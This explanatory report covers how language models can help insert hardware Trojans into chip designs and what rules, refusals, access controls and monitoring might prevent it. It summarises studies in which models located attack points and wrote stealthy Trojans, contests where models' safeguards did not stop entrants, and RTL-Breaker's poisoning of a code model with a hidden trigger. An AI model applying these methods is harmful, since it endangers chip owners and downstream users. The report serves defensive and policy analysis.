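# Preventing language models from producing malicious chip designs: ethical guidelines, refusals, access controls and monitoring

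## Hardware Trojans and the use of language models in chip design

A hardware Trojan is a malicious change hidden in the design or circuitry of a computer chip. The chip behaves normally until a certain condition is met, then does something its owner doesn't want, such as leaking an encryption key. Engineers have studied the problem since the 2000s, mostly because many companies handle a chip before it reaches a circuit board, and any of them could tamper with it. Chip designers now also use large language models, the technology behind assistants such as ChatGPT, which can write the code that defines a chip's circuits. Researchers have already used these models to insert Trojans into such code. Anyone who offers such a model now has to decide which requests it should answer and for whom, and how to detect abuse.

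### From specification to silicon

Chip design starts with a specification, a document in ordinary language that states what the chip must do and how fast. Hardware engineers turn it into register-transfer-level (RTL) code, often written in Verilog, which describes how data moves between the chip's storage elements on each tick of its clock. RTL code looks like software, but it describes circuits that all run at once and must meet limits on timing, area and power.

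Electronic design automation (EDA) tools then do most of the work of turning the RTL code into a physical layout. Synthesis converts the code into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. Place and route gives every gate a position and every connection a path in metal. The design team sends the finished layout to the factory, or foundry, in a handover that engineers call the tape-out.

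| Step | Who usually handles the design | What they pass on |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Architects at the company that wants the chip | A written document |
| RTL design | Hardware engineers, and outside vendors who sell finished blocks | RTL code |
| Functional verification | Verification engineers, often a separate team | Test results and bug reports, back to the RTL designers |
| Synthesis | Engineers running EDA tools | A netlist |
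| Place and route, physical checks | Layout engineers, in-house or on contract | A layout file |
| Fabrication | The foundry, often another company in another country | Silicon wafers |
| Packaging and final test | The foundry or a further contractor | Finished chips |

Anyone listed in the middle column could add a Trojan, but RTL code is the most convenient place to do so. It is readable text, a small addition can be enough, and the EDA tools will carry it through into gates, layout and silicon. An attacker at the foundry has to alter finished geometry instead. Language models are also used mostly for RTL code. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model for Verilog Code Generation*, divide the flow into seven phases and find that model-written Verilog mainly concerns the first three: specification, RTL design and functional verification.

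Tools check a design as it moves from step to step. In an example from *Agentic Electronic Design Automation* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026), the layout stage rejects a netlist that a tool has optimised if an equivalence check shows that it no longer matches the original. But this kind of check compares a step's output with its input. If a Trojan was already in the RTL code, the matching netlist will contain it too and still pass. To expose the Trojan, somebody has to compare the design with something more trusted, such as the specification or a clean reference (a trusted copy of the same design).

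### Trigger and payload

Engineers describe a Trojan by its trigger, the condition that activates it, and its payload, what it does once active. The trigger can be a particular input, an internal state of the chip, elapsed time or a signal from outside. A few Trojans have no trigger and are always on.

Attackers favour trigger conditions so rare that ordinary testing will almost never produce them. This is the main way a Trojan differs from a manufacturing defect. Defects occur at random, and factory tests are designed to find random faults, but an attacker puts a Trojan where the tests are unlikely to reach.

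Payloads usually have one of three effects. Some change the chip's function, so that it returns a wrong result or skips a security check. Others leak data, typically a secret key, by a route the specification does not mention. The rest deny service by making the chip slow down, stop, or wear out early. The categories can overlap. For example, a payload that switches off memory protection changes the chip's function to make a leak possible.

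### Why silicon is hard to patch

A software company that finds malicious code in its product can ship a corrected version the same day. A chip's logic consists of physical transistors and wires, so correcting it means changing the design, buying new masks (the stencils that print the layout onto silicon), manufacturing the chip again and replacing the chips already sold. Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) write in *Design Conductor* that a single tape-out can cost tens of millions of dollars, and conclude that fixing a bug in production "is not an option". They put the cost of bringing a new leading-edge design to market at well over $400 million and the time at 18 to 36 months. Verification is often estimated to account for more than half of the total spend.

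A manufacturer can sometimes work around a flaw in a finished chip with new firmware, or turn off the affected feature. Field-programmable gate arrays are chips whose logic the owner can reload, so a bad design on one can be repaired. In other cases, finding a Trojan after tape-out is usually too late, so safeguards that act earlier matter more than they would for ordinary software. The slow process helps a little, because weeks or months can pass between a model writing RTL code and a foundry making the chip, which leaves time to find the Trojan.

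### What language models do in chip design now

In 2023, the state of the art was for an engineer to design a chip by chatting with a language model. In *Chip-Chat* (Blocklove, Garg and colleagues, 2023), an experienced hardware engineer worked with ChatGPT-4 to design a small 8-bit processor with room for only 1,000 standard cells, the ready-made building blocks of a layout. The model wrote all of the processor's Verilog and most of its specification. The engineer sent 125 messages, had the model restart an answer 65 times, and copied information by hand from one chat to the next. The engineer also had to write the tests, because the model's tests often failed to compile. The design then went to manufacture on a shared production run. Blocklove and colleagues believed this was the first tape-out with hardware code written entirely by an AI, and they thought it unlikely that the model could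 have managed without the engineer.

Three years later that judgement no longer holds, at least for simple processors. The company Verkor built an agent called Design Conductor, a language model that runs in a loop, calls tools, reads the results and tries again. Krishna and colleagues gave it a 219-word requirements document, some manuals and a simulator that shows how a correct processor behaves. The agent wrote a design proposal and reviewed it, then wrote the RTL code and a test for each module. It ran the same programs on its design and on the simulator. When the results differed, it traced the signals back to the cause. In one case, the processor had failed to discard instructions it fetched by mistake after a jump. The agent then ran the layout tools, read their timing reports and revised the RTL code again.

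After 12 hours, the agent had a complete layout that met timing at 1.48 GHz, slightly below the 1.6 GHz target, with performance roughly that of a cheap laptop chip from 2011. The layout uses a research design kit that no foundry makes chips with, so nobody could have ordered this exact chip. Still, the agent covered every step from specification to layout file, and it needed few tools specific to hardware. Krishna and colleagues write that a command line, a file editor and the ability to start further copies of the model are generally enough. The model's provider may see only what looks like an ordinary coding session.

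Other groups have been building similar systems. Liu and colleagues searched the literature for agents that produce or check chip designs and found 1 from 2023, 25 from 2024, 46 from 2025 and 43 from the first eight months of 2026. Downing (2026) reports in *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* that the three large EDA vendors, Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens, now sell their own agents, though they mean different things by "autonomous" and all still use older tools to check the agents' work. In July, Synopsys (2026) announced a debugging workflow that it calls fully autonomous. According to Downing (2026), in *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*, the company's Autopilot platform has seven specialised agents that work alongside the customer's own models, and Synopsys planned to make it generally available by the end of 2026.

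The agent usually reads specifications, interprets errors and proposes repairs, while conventional tools do the simulation and synthesis, as *LLM for EDA in Front-End Design* (2026) recommends. Model developers have also begun to use their own products this way. On 18 November 2026 OpenAI described how its models had improved circuits in Jalapeño, its first custom chip for running AI models, and had designed a processor core from a specification.

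Agents still struggle with parts of chip design. *PDAGENT-BENCH* (2026), a set of 353 tasks from the layout stage, showed a substantial gap between what 11 leading models understood and what they could do with the tools. On a harder benchmark from Nvidia and the start-up ChipAgents, the best agent ran on Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and scored 16.6%, according to The Information's *Nvidia and ChipAgents Launch Evaluation For AI-Powered Chip Design*. These scores offer little reassurance, though, because adding a small malicious circuit to somebody else's working design is a much smaller job than producing a good design from nothing.

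### Requested, poisoned and accidental flaws

A language model can produce a bad design because a user asked for one, because somebody corrupted the model, or because the model made a mistake. The resulting code may look much the same in each case, but who knows about the flaw differs, and that determines which safeguards can work.

When a user requests a Trojan, the model is following instructions, and the victim is someone further down the chain, such as an employer, a customer who buys the finished block, or the owner of the chip. The provider can act on both the request and the person who made it. Rules, refusals, access controls and monitoring mainly address this case. However, a researcher who builds Trojan detectors needs malicious circuits as test data and may send almost the same request as an attacker.

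A user who asks a poisoned model for a legitimate design can get a flawed one. *RTL-Breaker* (Mankali, Bhandari and colleagues, 2024) showed how this could happen with Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta. The attack altered only the training data, pairing a particular cue with a flawed design in 4 to 5% of the examples for a given type of circuit. After training, the model wrote the flawed version when the cue appeared and a normal one otherwise. In two of the case studies, its score on VerilogEval, a standard test of Verilog writing, stayed at 95% and 97% of the clean model's, so a buyer relying on that test would have noticed little difference. Refusal training doesn't help because the request itself is harmless. The remedies are to vet the training data or perhaps to remove the planted behaviour afterwards with "unlearning" methods, which *LLMs for Secure Hardware Design and Related Problems*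 (Knechtel, Sinanoglu and Karri, 2026) discusses.

Accidental flaws are probably the most common of the three. *HardSecBench* (Chen, Shuai and colleagues, 2026) gave models 924 hardware and firmware tasks that described only what the code should do, then tested whether the code also contained the protections a careful engineer would add. A typical failure is a register that is supposed to lock after one write but stays writable through a second interface. In single attempts, the models passed 74 to 94% of the functional checks but only 28 to 43% of the security checks. Rounds of feedback on functional errors raised the functional rates to at least 93%, while the security rates reached only 37 to 46%. General reminders about security helped several of the stronger models, and naming the type of weakness helped more. Most of the models were from 2025, so current ones may well do better. Even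 so, in an investigation of misuse, a missing protection in model-written code is weak evidence that anyone asked for it to be left out.

### Four safeguards, and where the model runs

Rules state what users may and may not do with a model, and give everyone else involved a standard to apply. The model's maker enforces some of these rules by training it to refuse certain requests. Access controls decide who can use which abilities, for instance by reserving sensitive hardware work for people whose identity and employer the provider has verified. Monitoring means that the provider examines how people use the model and can step in when something looks wrong. Refusals can fail because the model can judge a request only from what it can infer from the conversation, while a monitoring team can look at an account's whole history but may see the problem only after the user has the code.

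How many of the four safeguards (ethical guidelines, refusals, access controls and monitoring) are available depends on where the model runs. A hosted model stays on its provider's computers, and users send it requests over the internet. The provider can log those requests, block an account or change the model quickly. Users cannot inspect the model, and Blocklove and colleagues noted that they could not examine ChatGPT's parameters or how it produced its answers. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run it. Its maker can publish rules and train it to refuse certain requests before release, but cannot see how people use it on their own computers, and they can retrain it to stop refusing.

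In chip design this gap is large. Yang and colleagues counted 383 uses of general-purpose models across 102 papers on Verilog generation, and 204 of those were of open models. The distinction between open and closed models is also blurred, because many companies host open-weight models as a paid service. These companies can check their customers and monitor requests much as the original maker would, if they choose to. An EDA vendor whose platform accepts the customer's own model is in a harder position, because it may control the design tools but not the model that operates them.

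## What a language model adds for an attacker

To put a Trojan into a chip, an attacker needs a copy of the RTL code, a place in the supply chain from which altered code will reach the foundry, enough design skill to write the Trojan without breaking the chip, and a way past verification. A language model can supply much of the design skill. It may also help with verification, though there is less evidence for this. It cannot give an attacker a place in the supply chain. The threat from a model therefore depends heavily on who uses it, and a provider or chip company should estimate that threat before paying for safeguards.

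### Four things an attacker needs

| Need | What a model supplies | How experiments have treated it |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the RTL code | Little, if the design is secret | They usually hand the code to the attacker |
| A place in the supply chain | Nothing | They assume it |
| Design skill | A lot: it explains unfamiliar code, finds where to make the change and writes it | They test it directly |
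| A way past verification | Some help, of uncertain value | They use simple tests and few detectors |

Attackers differ in what they already have. In *Unleashing GHOST*, Faruque, Jamieson and colleagues (2024) assume that the attacker is a system integrator, a company that buys finished blocks of RTL code and combines them into one chip. The integrator already has the code and a place to insert a malicious change, but little time to study a block that somebody else wrote. Everyone further down the supply chain receives only the altered version, so they have no clean copy to compare it with. A student with a chatbot, by contrast, has plenty of help with the design but no access to a chip to put it in.

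Many Trojans also require somebody to gain access to the finished chip and trigger them, for example by running a program on the computer that contains it. The attacker may therefore have to break in a second time, months or years after the first.

### Finding one file among 96

In *Harnessing the Power of General-Purpose LLMs in Hardware Trojan Design* (2024), Kokolakis, Moschos and Keromytis of Georgia Tech examine the case of a rogue employee. They assume the attacker already knows how engineers design, simulate and lay out chips, but doesn't know the particular design and would take too long to read all of it.

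The researchers' main target was CVA6, an open-source processor that can run Linux. Its code fills 96 files and about 28,500 lines, far more than the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models of the time could take in at once. So they first asked the model which part of the processor handled the function they wanted to attack, which narrowed the search for the payload's location from 96 files to one. The model then summarised that file, identified the relevant lines and wrote the change.

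Kokolakis and colleagues loaded the altered processor onto a field-programmable gate array and started Linux. Once they had triggered the Trojan, an ordinary program could overwrite memory reserved for the operating system. In a second test, it crashed the machine. The Trojan added 30 lookup tables, the array's basic logic elements, to a design that used about 72,600, an increase of roughly 0.04%.

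People still did much of the work. They chose the attack, decided what to ask and in what order, and had to check that the processor still worked. In the attack scenarios that Kokolakis and colleagues tried, no conversation took more than six prompts, but the team had to repeat some steps up to six times. They also note that they used a single general-purpose model on a small set of designs.

Kokolakis and colleagues argue that a language model could widen the pool of likely attackers from the team that wrote the block to any engineer at the company with access to the design servers. This is the most useful finding for a threat estimate. Current agents can search a whole code base by themselves, so even narrowing down the files now takes the user little effort.

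### New York University's contest

Much-cited evidence that novices can do this comes from the AI Hardware Attack Challenge, which New York University (NYU) ran over two years as part of CSAW, its annual student security event. *Lowering the Bar*, a 2025 paper by Jason Blocklove, Hammond Pearce and Ramesh Karri, describes the results. According to NYU Tandon's *AI tools can help hackers plant hidden flaws in computer chips*, the organisers asked entrants to use generative AI to insert exploitable flaws into open-source designs, including processors and encryption hardware, and to demonstrate a working attack.

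Some teams used the model to understand the design, find a weak point and write fairly simple malicious code. The most effective entries were automated tools that analysed the code, picked a location and inserted a Trojan with almost no human involvement. The resulting flaws gave access to protected memory, leaked encryption keys or crashed the system. The models' built-in safeguards did not stop the entrants.

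Two entries came from undergraduate teams with minimal knowledge of chip design or security, and both produced flaws rated medium to high in severity. This is evidence that a model can substitute for training, but it does not show that either flaw would have reached a finished chip. An entrant's copy of the contest rules, hw-ti-encryption's *CSAW Competition*, lists a theoretical Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) score as the measure of severity. CVSS rates how easily somebody could exploit a flaw and how much damage would follow, assuming the flaw is already in the product. Entries earned separate points for stealth, with extra points for hiding from existing scanners and tests.

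The contest also gave every team the source code, and nobody had to get a change past a colleague, so the undergraduates showed only that they could meet one of the four needs. NYU Tandon's account does not give the number of inexperienced teams that failed, so the two successes can't be converted into a success rate. Brooklyn Eagle's *Brooklyn researchers warn AI can be weaponized to plant flaws* (2025) overstated the result by calling the Trojans "undetectable", where NYU Tandon had written "hard-to-detect".

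### GHOST's 27 attempts

GHOST, the automated tool that Faruque and colleagues built, provides a count of failures, which the contest does not. The models are old now, so its numbers are mainly of historical interest, but people still quote them.

The team tested GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B on three small designs: a memory controller of 52 lines, a serial port of 430 lines and an encryption core of 768 lines. For each design, they asked each model for one Trojan to change the design's function, one to leak data and one to deny service, which made nine attempts per model. A Trojan counted as a success only if the code compiled, the chip worked normally while the Trojan was dormant, the payload worked when triggered, and all of this remained true after synthesis.

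| Model | Attempts | Compiled | Normal while dormant | Payload worked | Survived synthesis | 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 52% to 99.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9 | 8 | 7 | 5 | 5 | 21% to 86% |
| Llama 3 70B | 9 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0.3% to 48% |

The three models' code compiled equally often, but the models differed in whether they could analyze the design well enough to add something to it without breaking it.

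The last column is not in the paper but can be calculated. Suppose GPT-4's true success rate is *p*. The chance of at least eight successes in nine attempts is then 9*p*⁸(1 − *p*) + *p*⁹, which falls to 2.5% when *p* is about 0.52. The chance of eight or fewer is 1 − *p*⁹, which falls to 2.5% when *p* is about 0.997. Any rate between those values is compatible with the result, so the true rate could easily be 60% or 95%, although the abstract reports 88.9%. The data suggest that GPT-4 was better than Llama 3 but don't show whether it was better than Gemini.

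Even this interval is probably too narrow, because it assumes repeated draws from the same kind of task. GPT-4 made one attempt at each of nine different tasks, all on small designs, so the result is very weak evidence of how it would have done on a commercial processor.

An attacker can also make up for a low success rate by trying again. The journal version, *Unleashing GHOST* (2025), includes a further test of Llama 3 on the memory controller, in which two of ten attempts succeeded. If the true rate were 20% and each attempt were independent, ten attempts would give an 89% chance of at least one working Trojan. Each attempt takes the model a second or two. But another 20 attempts with less complete instructions produced no Trojan that worked all the way through synthesis, and the researchers had to write the tests of the payload by hand. An attacker using Llama 3 would still need to know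 what to ask for and how to recognise a success.

### The claim that the Trojans evade detection

GHOST produced 14 working Trojans across the three models. The team tested them with HW2VEC, a machine-learning detector that represents a circuit as a graph and looks for suspicious structure. The detector finished on nine and missed all of them. On the other five, it exceeded a four-hour limit without producing a result. The preprint's abstract reports that 100% of the Trojans evaded the detector, a figure that includes the five unfinished runs.

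The journal version corrects this in its abstract, which limits the 100% evasion figure to the Trojans on which the detector finished within the time limit. That figure is accurate, but it is based on only nine Trojans, and a detector that catches a quarter of such Trojans would still miss all nine about 7.5% of the time.

A bigger problem is that HW2VEC gave results only for kinds of design that were missing from its training data. That data included encryption cores of the same type as GHOST's, but no memory controllers or serial ports. All nine misses were on memory controllers and serial ports, and all five timeouts were on the encryption core. *Unleashing GHOST* acknowledges the gap in the training data and offers it as a possible explanation for the misses. It also notes that the team ran HW2VEC on a laptop, where it was much slower than its makers had reported.

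Several of the Trojans would probably have failed an ordinary inspection. By the journal version's calculation, three would trigger by themselves within about 10 milliseconds of normal use. They passed the dormancy check because the team used the test programs that came with each design, which evidently did not expose them. Two of these three also increased the number of cells in their designs, by 41% and 23%, which a design team that tracks area would want explained. Before the researchers cleaned them up, 12 of the 14 Trojans contained names that a plain text search would have flagged.

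### Newer models and newer contests

Later models appear capable of stronger attacks, with the same doubts about detection. In *CITADEL*, Thangellamudi, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to produce 15 Trojans in five designs, including a processor and a small system-on-chip. All 15 compiled, worked when triggered and survived synthesis, and the chips behaved normally through up to 100,000 random test inputs. The paper does not report how many attempts it took to produce the Trojans.

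CITADEL requires a person to make some of the decisions. The model ranks known types of hardware weakness by how well they suit the design, a person picks one and chooses the exact signal to alter, and the model writes the change. At Georgia Tech, a person chose the attack, and the model found the code to change as well as writing the change. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4, given the same instructions as GPT-5, often produced unstable logic or Trojans that triggered too easily, and some models refused the work.

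Thangellamudi and colleagues write that their Trojans "consistently evade existing detection methods". They cite the known limits of detectors but don't report running one on the 15 Trojans. Staying dormant through 100,000 random inputs is a much weaker result, because even a simple trigger can do it. A particular 32-bit value turns up by chance about once in 4.3 billion random inputs. A verification team can also read the code, check which parts its tests never exercised, and write tests for those parts.

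Detectors can improve too. *TrojanGYM* (2026) used agents built on newer models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, to generate Trojans that a detector missed. An improved detector then caught 60% of the hardest cases, up from 0%. This suggests that a 0% detection rate can reflect a weak detector as much as a strong attack.

The student contests have also become harder. In the 2025 final, teams had to alter OpenTitan, an open-source security chip, and show that it still passed its standard tests. RPI's *Team TitanBreakers Places Third in 2025 CSAW AI Hardware Attack Challenges* (2025) describes how one team read the documentation and code, worked out where secrets might leak, and had language models draft tests and small changes, which the members reviewed by hand. They found four exploitable bugs and also inserted Trojans. The members were skilled and had a professor as mentor. CSAW's *AI Hardware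 Attack* (2025) lists them as sharing third place with Md Omar Faruque, first author of GHOST. A good result in this contest therefore doesn't always show what novices can do.

CSAW's *AI Hardware Attack Challenge 2026* (2026) gave entrants a bitstream, the file that configures a field-programmable gate array, instead of source code. They had to work out from it how the hardware functioned before adding a Trojan. The rules allowed ordinary software tools but no human-written Trojan or exploit. The challenge tests whether an attacker needs the RTL code at all, as earlier experiments assumed. If many teams succeeded, the first row of the table of needs would have to change, at least for designs on reprogrammable chips.

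Two other contests in 2026 addressed further gaps. In IEEE HOST's *AI-based Hardware Attacks (AHA!) Challenge* (2026), teams spent one week using AI to insert Trojans and a later week using AI to find other teams' Trojans. That format could show how often model-written Trojans get past a defender who is looking for them, but the list of winners, IEEE HOST's *HOST 2026 Awards* (2026), gives no detection rates. At the Design Automation Conference in July, the Texas A&M SETH Lab's *Autonomous LLM Silicon Red-Teaming & Hardware Exploitation Challenge* (2026) asked for agents that attack chip designs with as little human help as possible, and judged them partly on success rate.

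Such contests can overstate how well flaws are detected, because the original designs are often public. Rostami, Singh and colleagues (2026) found in *AttackonCTF* that language models detected 83% of the planted flaws in the HackTheSilicon competition by comparing text rather than reasoning about security. Detection fell by as much as 78.6% when the researchers rewrote the code without changing its function, so a defender without a clean reference can't count on the 83% rate.

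### Estimating uplift

Uplift is how much more an attacker achieves with a model than without it. The NYU contest, GHOST, CITADEL and the Georgia Tech study didn't measure uplift, because none of them had a control group that did the same task without a model. They show what people can do with a model, but not how many of those people could have done it anyway.

The baseline for judging what a language model adds should be an insider who already has a textbook, a search engine and a program for inserting Trojans. Faruque and colleagues list eight earlier programs of this kind that use no language model. Many need a person to configure them or a long period of training, and several work on netlists instead of RTL code, so a language model is probably easier to use.

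A proper experiment would randomly assign engineers with similar experience to work with or without a model, and give both groups the same unfamiliar design. A separate verification team would then examine the results without knowing which designs contained Trojans. Researchers would record how long each person took, whether the Trojan worked, and whether the verification team found it. If 50% succeeded without a model and 80% with one, the study would need about 39 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A large chip company or a model provider could easily run a study of this size.

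Until such numbers exist, a company can make a rough estimate by counting people. As an invented example, suppose 200 employees can change its RTL code, and ten of them know a certain block well enough to hide a Trojan in it unaided. If a model brought all 200 up to that level, the number of capable insiders would rise twentyfold. If the company then allowed only 20 people to change that block, the number would drop to 20, however good the model was. The company can also use the estimate to decide where a second reviewer would help most, since that reviewer may catch a Trojan the first one missed.

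None of this shows how likely an attack is. According to NYU Tandon, Blocklove said that hardware security researchers are "getting ahead of problems that don't exist in the real world yet". That was one expert's view in 2025, not the result of a search through manufactured chips, and a successful Trojan would go unnoticed. Still, it means that safeguards are certain to burden legitimate users for a benefit that is so far hypothetical.

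Most users who ask a language model for a Trojan could not get it into a product, even with the model's help. The few who could are engineers at design houses, block vendors and integrators, who are also the model provider's most typical chip-design customers. Confirming that a user works for a chip company therefore does not rule out the attacker that Kokolakis and colleagues describe.

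## Writing the rules on permitted and forbidden use

A usage rule has to specify which acts are forbidden, whose designs it protects, what permission makes an act legitimate, and what happens to someone who breaks it. Allowing professionals and forbidding everyone else isn't enough, because the most likely attackers are also ordinary customers.

Permission is the hardest part to write because the usual rule, that the owner must consent, comes from software. A company that hires someone to break into its own network would itself suffer from a real break-in, so its consent is enough. In chip design, the owner of the code may be the attacker. The system integrator that Faruque and colleagues imagined has every right to handle the blocks it combines, and the victims are the customers who buy the finished chip. A rule that requires only the owner's consent could fail to stop that integrator.

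### Model providers' policies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have no rule specifically about chip designs. The closest is a clause in Anthropic's *Usage Policy* that forbids unauthorized tools for persistent remote access that operate beneath a system's normal security, "including firmware modifications or hardware implants". The clause is in a section on attacks against computers and networks, which Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) introduced from September 2025. It would cover a Trojan that lets an outsider into a machine. A Trojan that makes a chip wear out early gives nobody remote access, so it would have to fall under the ban on malware and "other types of malicious code". That is a natural reading, since RTL is code, but a user could dispute it.

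OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid the "destruction, compromise, or breach of another's system or property", including malicious cyber activity. "Property" is broad enough to cover a client's RTL code or a customer's chip. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans content that facilitates malware or harms other people's infrastructure or services.

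| Provider | Does the policy name hardware? | Most relevant ban | Exception for security research | Stated response to a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, but only implants for remote access | Hidden remote access tools; malicious code | Lawful work on systems the user owns or operates, with the owner's authorization, or within a bug bounty or disclosure programme | Warning, throttling, limits, suspension or termination |
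| OpenAI | No | Compromising another's system or property | No general one; OpenAI may approve specific partners case by case | Loss of access or other penalties, with an appeal |
| Google | No | Malware; harm to others' infrastructure | Google may make exceptions for educational or scientific reasons, or where public benefit outweighs the harm | None in the policy itself |

Anthropic's exception is the most useful to researchers, because they can tell from reading it whether their work qualifies. The word "may" in Google's policy leaves them uncertain. OpenAI's policy has no general exception, but its ban covers only *another's* property, so someone who puts a Trojan into their own design and keeps it there probably breaks no rule.

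Anthropic's wording has the ownership problem, though, because the rogue integrator could say it was testing a system it owned. The exception covers only lawful activity, which should defeat that argument, but the law on malicious designs is unclear in places.

Some clauses written for other purposes also hinder defenders. Anthropic forbids customers to use its models' outputs to train an AI model without prior authorization. A main purpose of Trojan datasets is to train detectors, many of which are AI models. On a plain reading, a researcher who generates such a dataset with Claude needs Anthropic's permission, even if the Trojans never leave the laboratory. OpenAI's equivalent clause covers only models meant as substitutes for its own, which would hardly include a Trojan detector. But OpenAI also forbids "unsolicited safety testing", which could apply to an outsider who checks whether its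 models refuse to write Trojans.

### Terms for chip-design tools

EDA vendors' published terms mostly protect the vendors' own intellectual property. They are no more specific about malicious designs, even though chip design is the vendors' whole business.

Siemens' *Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2026) cover the AI services in its software generally, not chip design specifically. They forbid customers to break the law or violate anyone else's rights. A Trojan in a client's chip would very likely do one or the other, but the terms do not mention malicious code, hardware or security research. They also forbid customers to use the services to train or improve AI other than Siemens' own, which again affects people who build detectors. Siemens has a separate set of basic rules for its cloud services, the *Acceptable Use Policy (AUP)* (2026).

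Synopsys's *Cloud Services Agreement*, the general agreement for its cloud tools, covers more of the problem, perhaps by accident. Customers may work only on "your own Designs", for their own benefit, and may not create or modify designs for third parties. They must not upload data that is illegal, deceptive or fraudulent, and a disguised Trojan is arguably deceptive. They must also monitor their own users' compliance, and Synopsys can end the agreement if a customer doesn't fix a breach within 15 days of written notice. An auditor who inserts test Trojans into a client's design could break the first of these rules as easily as a saboteur could, and would do better to work under the client's licence.

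Arm, which designs processor cores for other companies' chips, has a virtual assistant whose terms forbid users to submit input that contains "any virus, malware or malicious code". If that covers RTL code, an engineer who submits a suspicious file to ask whether it is safe may be in breach, but an attacker who submits a clean file and asks the assistant to add a Trojan does not break this particular clause.

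An engineer may have to follow several of these documents at once. Anthropic's policy covers people who use other companies' products built on Claude, so it applies to an EDA vendor's customers when they use such a product, even where the vendor's own terms don't address a particular use.

### Professional codes and ethics statements

Chip engineers also have professional codes, which are older and much more general. Members of IEEE, the main professional body for electrical engineers, agree to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public" and not to injure others through malicious actions. In the 2020 text that Idaho State University gives its students, members also agree to promptly disclose anything that might endanger the public. An engineer bound by the code therefore has a duty not to write a Trojan and to report one found in a colleague's code.

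The ACM, the equivalent body for computing, adopted its current code in 2018. Under the code, members should avoid harm, design secure systems, and access other people's systems only with authorization or when the public good compels it. Engineers must largely judge for themselves when that last exception applies. The code also allows for systems that cause harm on purpose. Those responsible should make sure the harm is ethically justified, but they don't have to ask anyone outside the project. An engineer who adds a secret off switch at a government's request could sincerely believe that it serves the public good. Both bodies can discipline members, but people can usually design chips without belonging to either.

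Research papers offer some evidence of how people apply such principles when nobody enforces them. *On the Ethics of Using LLMs for Offensive Security* (Happe and Cito, 2025) reviews 16 papers that describe 15 prototypes for hacking with language models. Thirteen of the prototypes came with some mention of ethics.

That figure is weak evidence of restraint, because a mention could be a single paragraph that took almost no effort to write. Only one paper reported involving an ethics board, and researchers released the code for ten of the 15 prototypes. Some statements also seemed inconsistent with the results. One team reported that models using its tool fully succeeded at multistage attacks in five of ten test environments, but wrote in its ethics section that the tool's few capabilities limited the harm it could do. About half of the papers described an isolated test environment, but Happe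 and Cito point out that this typically protects the researchers' own machines and not necessarily anyone else.

Releasing code isn't proof of irresponsibility. Happe and Cito favour openness, arguing that security professionals have long shared general-purpose attack tools and that defenders benefit. Happe is an author of three of the papers they reviewed, so they are not neutral. The papers also concern software, where defenders can patch a flaw once it is public, and the argument for openness is much weaker for chips already in use. A better test of a hardware paper would be whether its authors kept their Trojans out of real products, told defenders how to find them, and made claims about risk that fit their results.

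### Laws on attack tools

Criminal law can apply to people who ignore both policies and codes. Legislators wrote the main computer crime statutes with software and networks in mind, so applying them to RTL code takes some interpretation.

The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 fits most easily. Section 3A makes it an offence to make, adapt or supply an "article" intending it to be used to gain unauthorised access to a computer or to impair one. It is also an offence to supply an article believing that such use is likely, or to obtain one intending to use it that way. An article includes any program or data in electronic form, so an RTL file should qualify even if the chip is never manufactured. Somebody who asks a model for a Trojan in order to attack a customer could therefore commit an offence long before tape-out.

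The test of belief matters to people who publish Trojan datasets because, even though they don't intend an attack, a prosecutor might ask whether they thought one likely. Under Crown Prosecution Service guidance, prosecutors should consider whether the developer made the article solely for crime and whether it is in wide legitimate use. A labelled dataset used by people who build detectors should pass comfortably.

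The EU's 2013 directive on attacks against information systems requires member states to criminalise making or distributing certain tools, if the person acts without right and intends them to be used for an attack. These include a "computer programme" designed or adapted primarily for such attacks. RTL code describes a circuit rather than giving a processor instructions, so a defendant could argue that it isn't a programme. The older Budapest Convention on Cybercrime uses the broader phrase "a device, including a computer program", which would suit a chip better. The directive sets a minimum, and national laws can go further. The directive's preamble makes clear that producing tools to test the security of products or systems is not a crime without the intention to attack.

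The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act has no general offence of making an attack tool. Its closest provision applies to someone who knowingly transmits a program, information, code or command and thereby intentionally damages a protected computer without authorization. Damage means impairing the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. A Trojan that disables a chip fits this definition, while one that leaks a key fits less well, although using the key to get into a machine would be a separate offence. If nobody has yet triggered the Trojan, prosecutors would probably have to charge an attempt or a conspiracy.

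The US law on unauthorized access is of limited use against a rogue employee. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who searched a database in return for a bribe had not exceeded his authorized access, because he was entitled to use the database. An engineer who is entitled to open the RTL code is in a similar position, whatever the motive. The law's damage provision can still apply. In *United States v. Thomas* (2017), an appeals court upheld the conviction of an IT manager who sabotaged systems that his job allowed him to administer.

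Liability under all of these laws depends on intent. US law rules out civil suits under the Act for negligent hardware design, so a victim has to show more than carelessness. The design file rarely shows intent, so prosecutors would look for other evidence, such as a contract for testing, an attempt to hide the change from reviewers, or the engineer's messages to the model. Those messages could be unusually good evidence, since they may record what the engineer asked for and why.

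### The EU code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, does not name hardware Trojans or chip design. Providers that follow its safety chapter assess four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; harmful manipulation; and "cyber offence". The last covers help with large-scale, sophisticated cyber-attacks, including help that makes them much easier for new attackers.

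A Trojan in a processor that sells by the million could count as large-scale, but one in a small batch of industrial controllers might not, unless the controllers run critical infrastructure. Providers must also look for serious risks beyond these four, so a provider concerned about Trojans would have grounds to test for them, but the code doesn't require a test specific to chip design.

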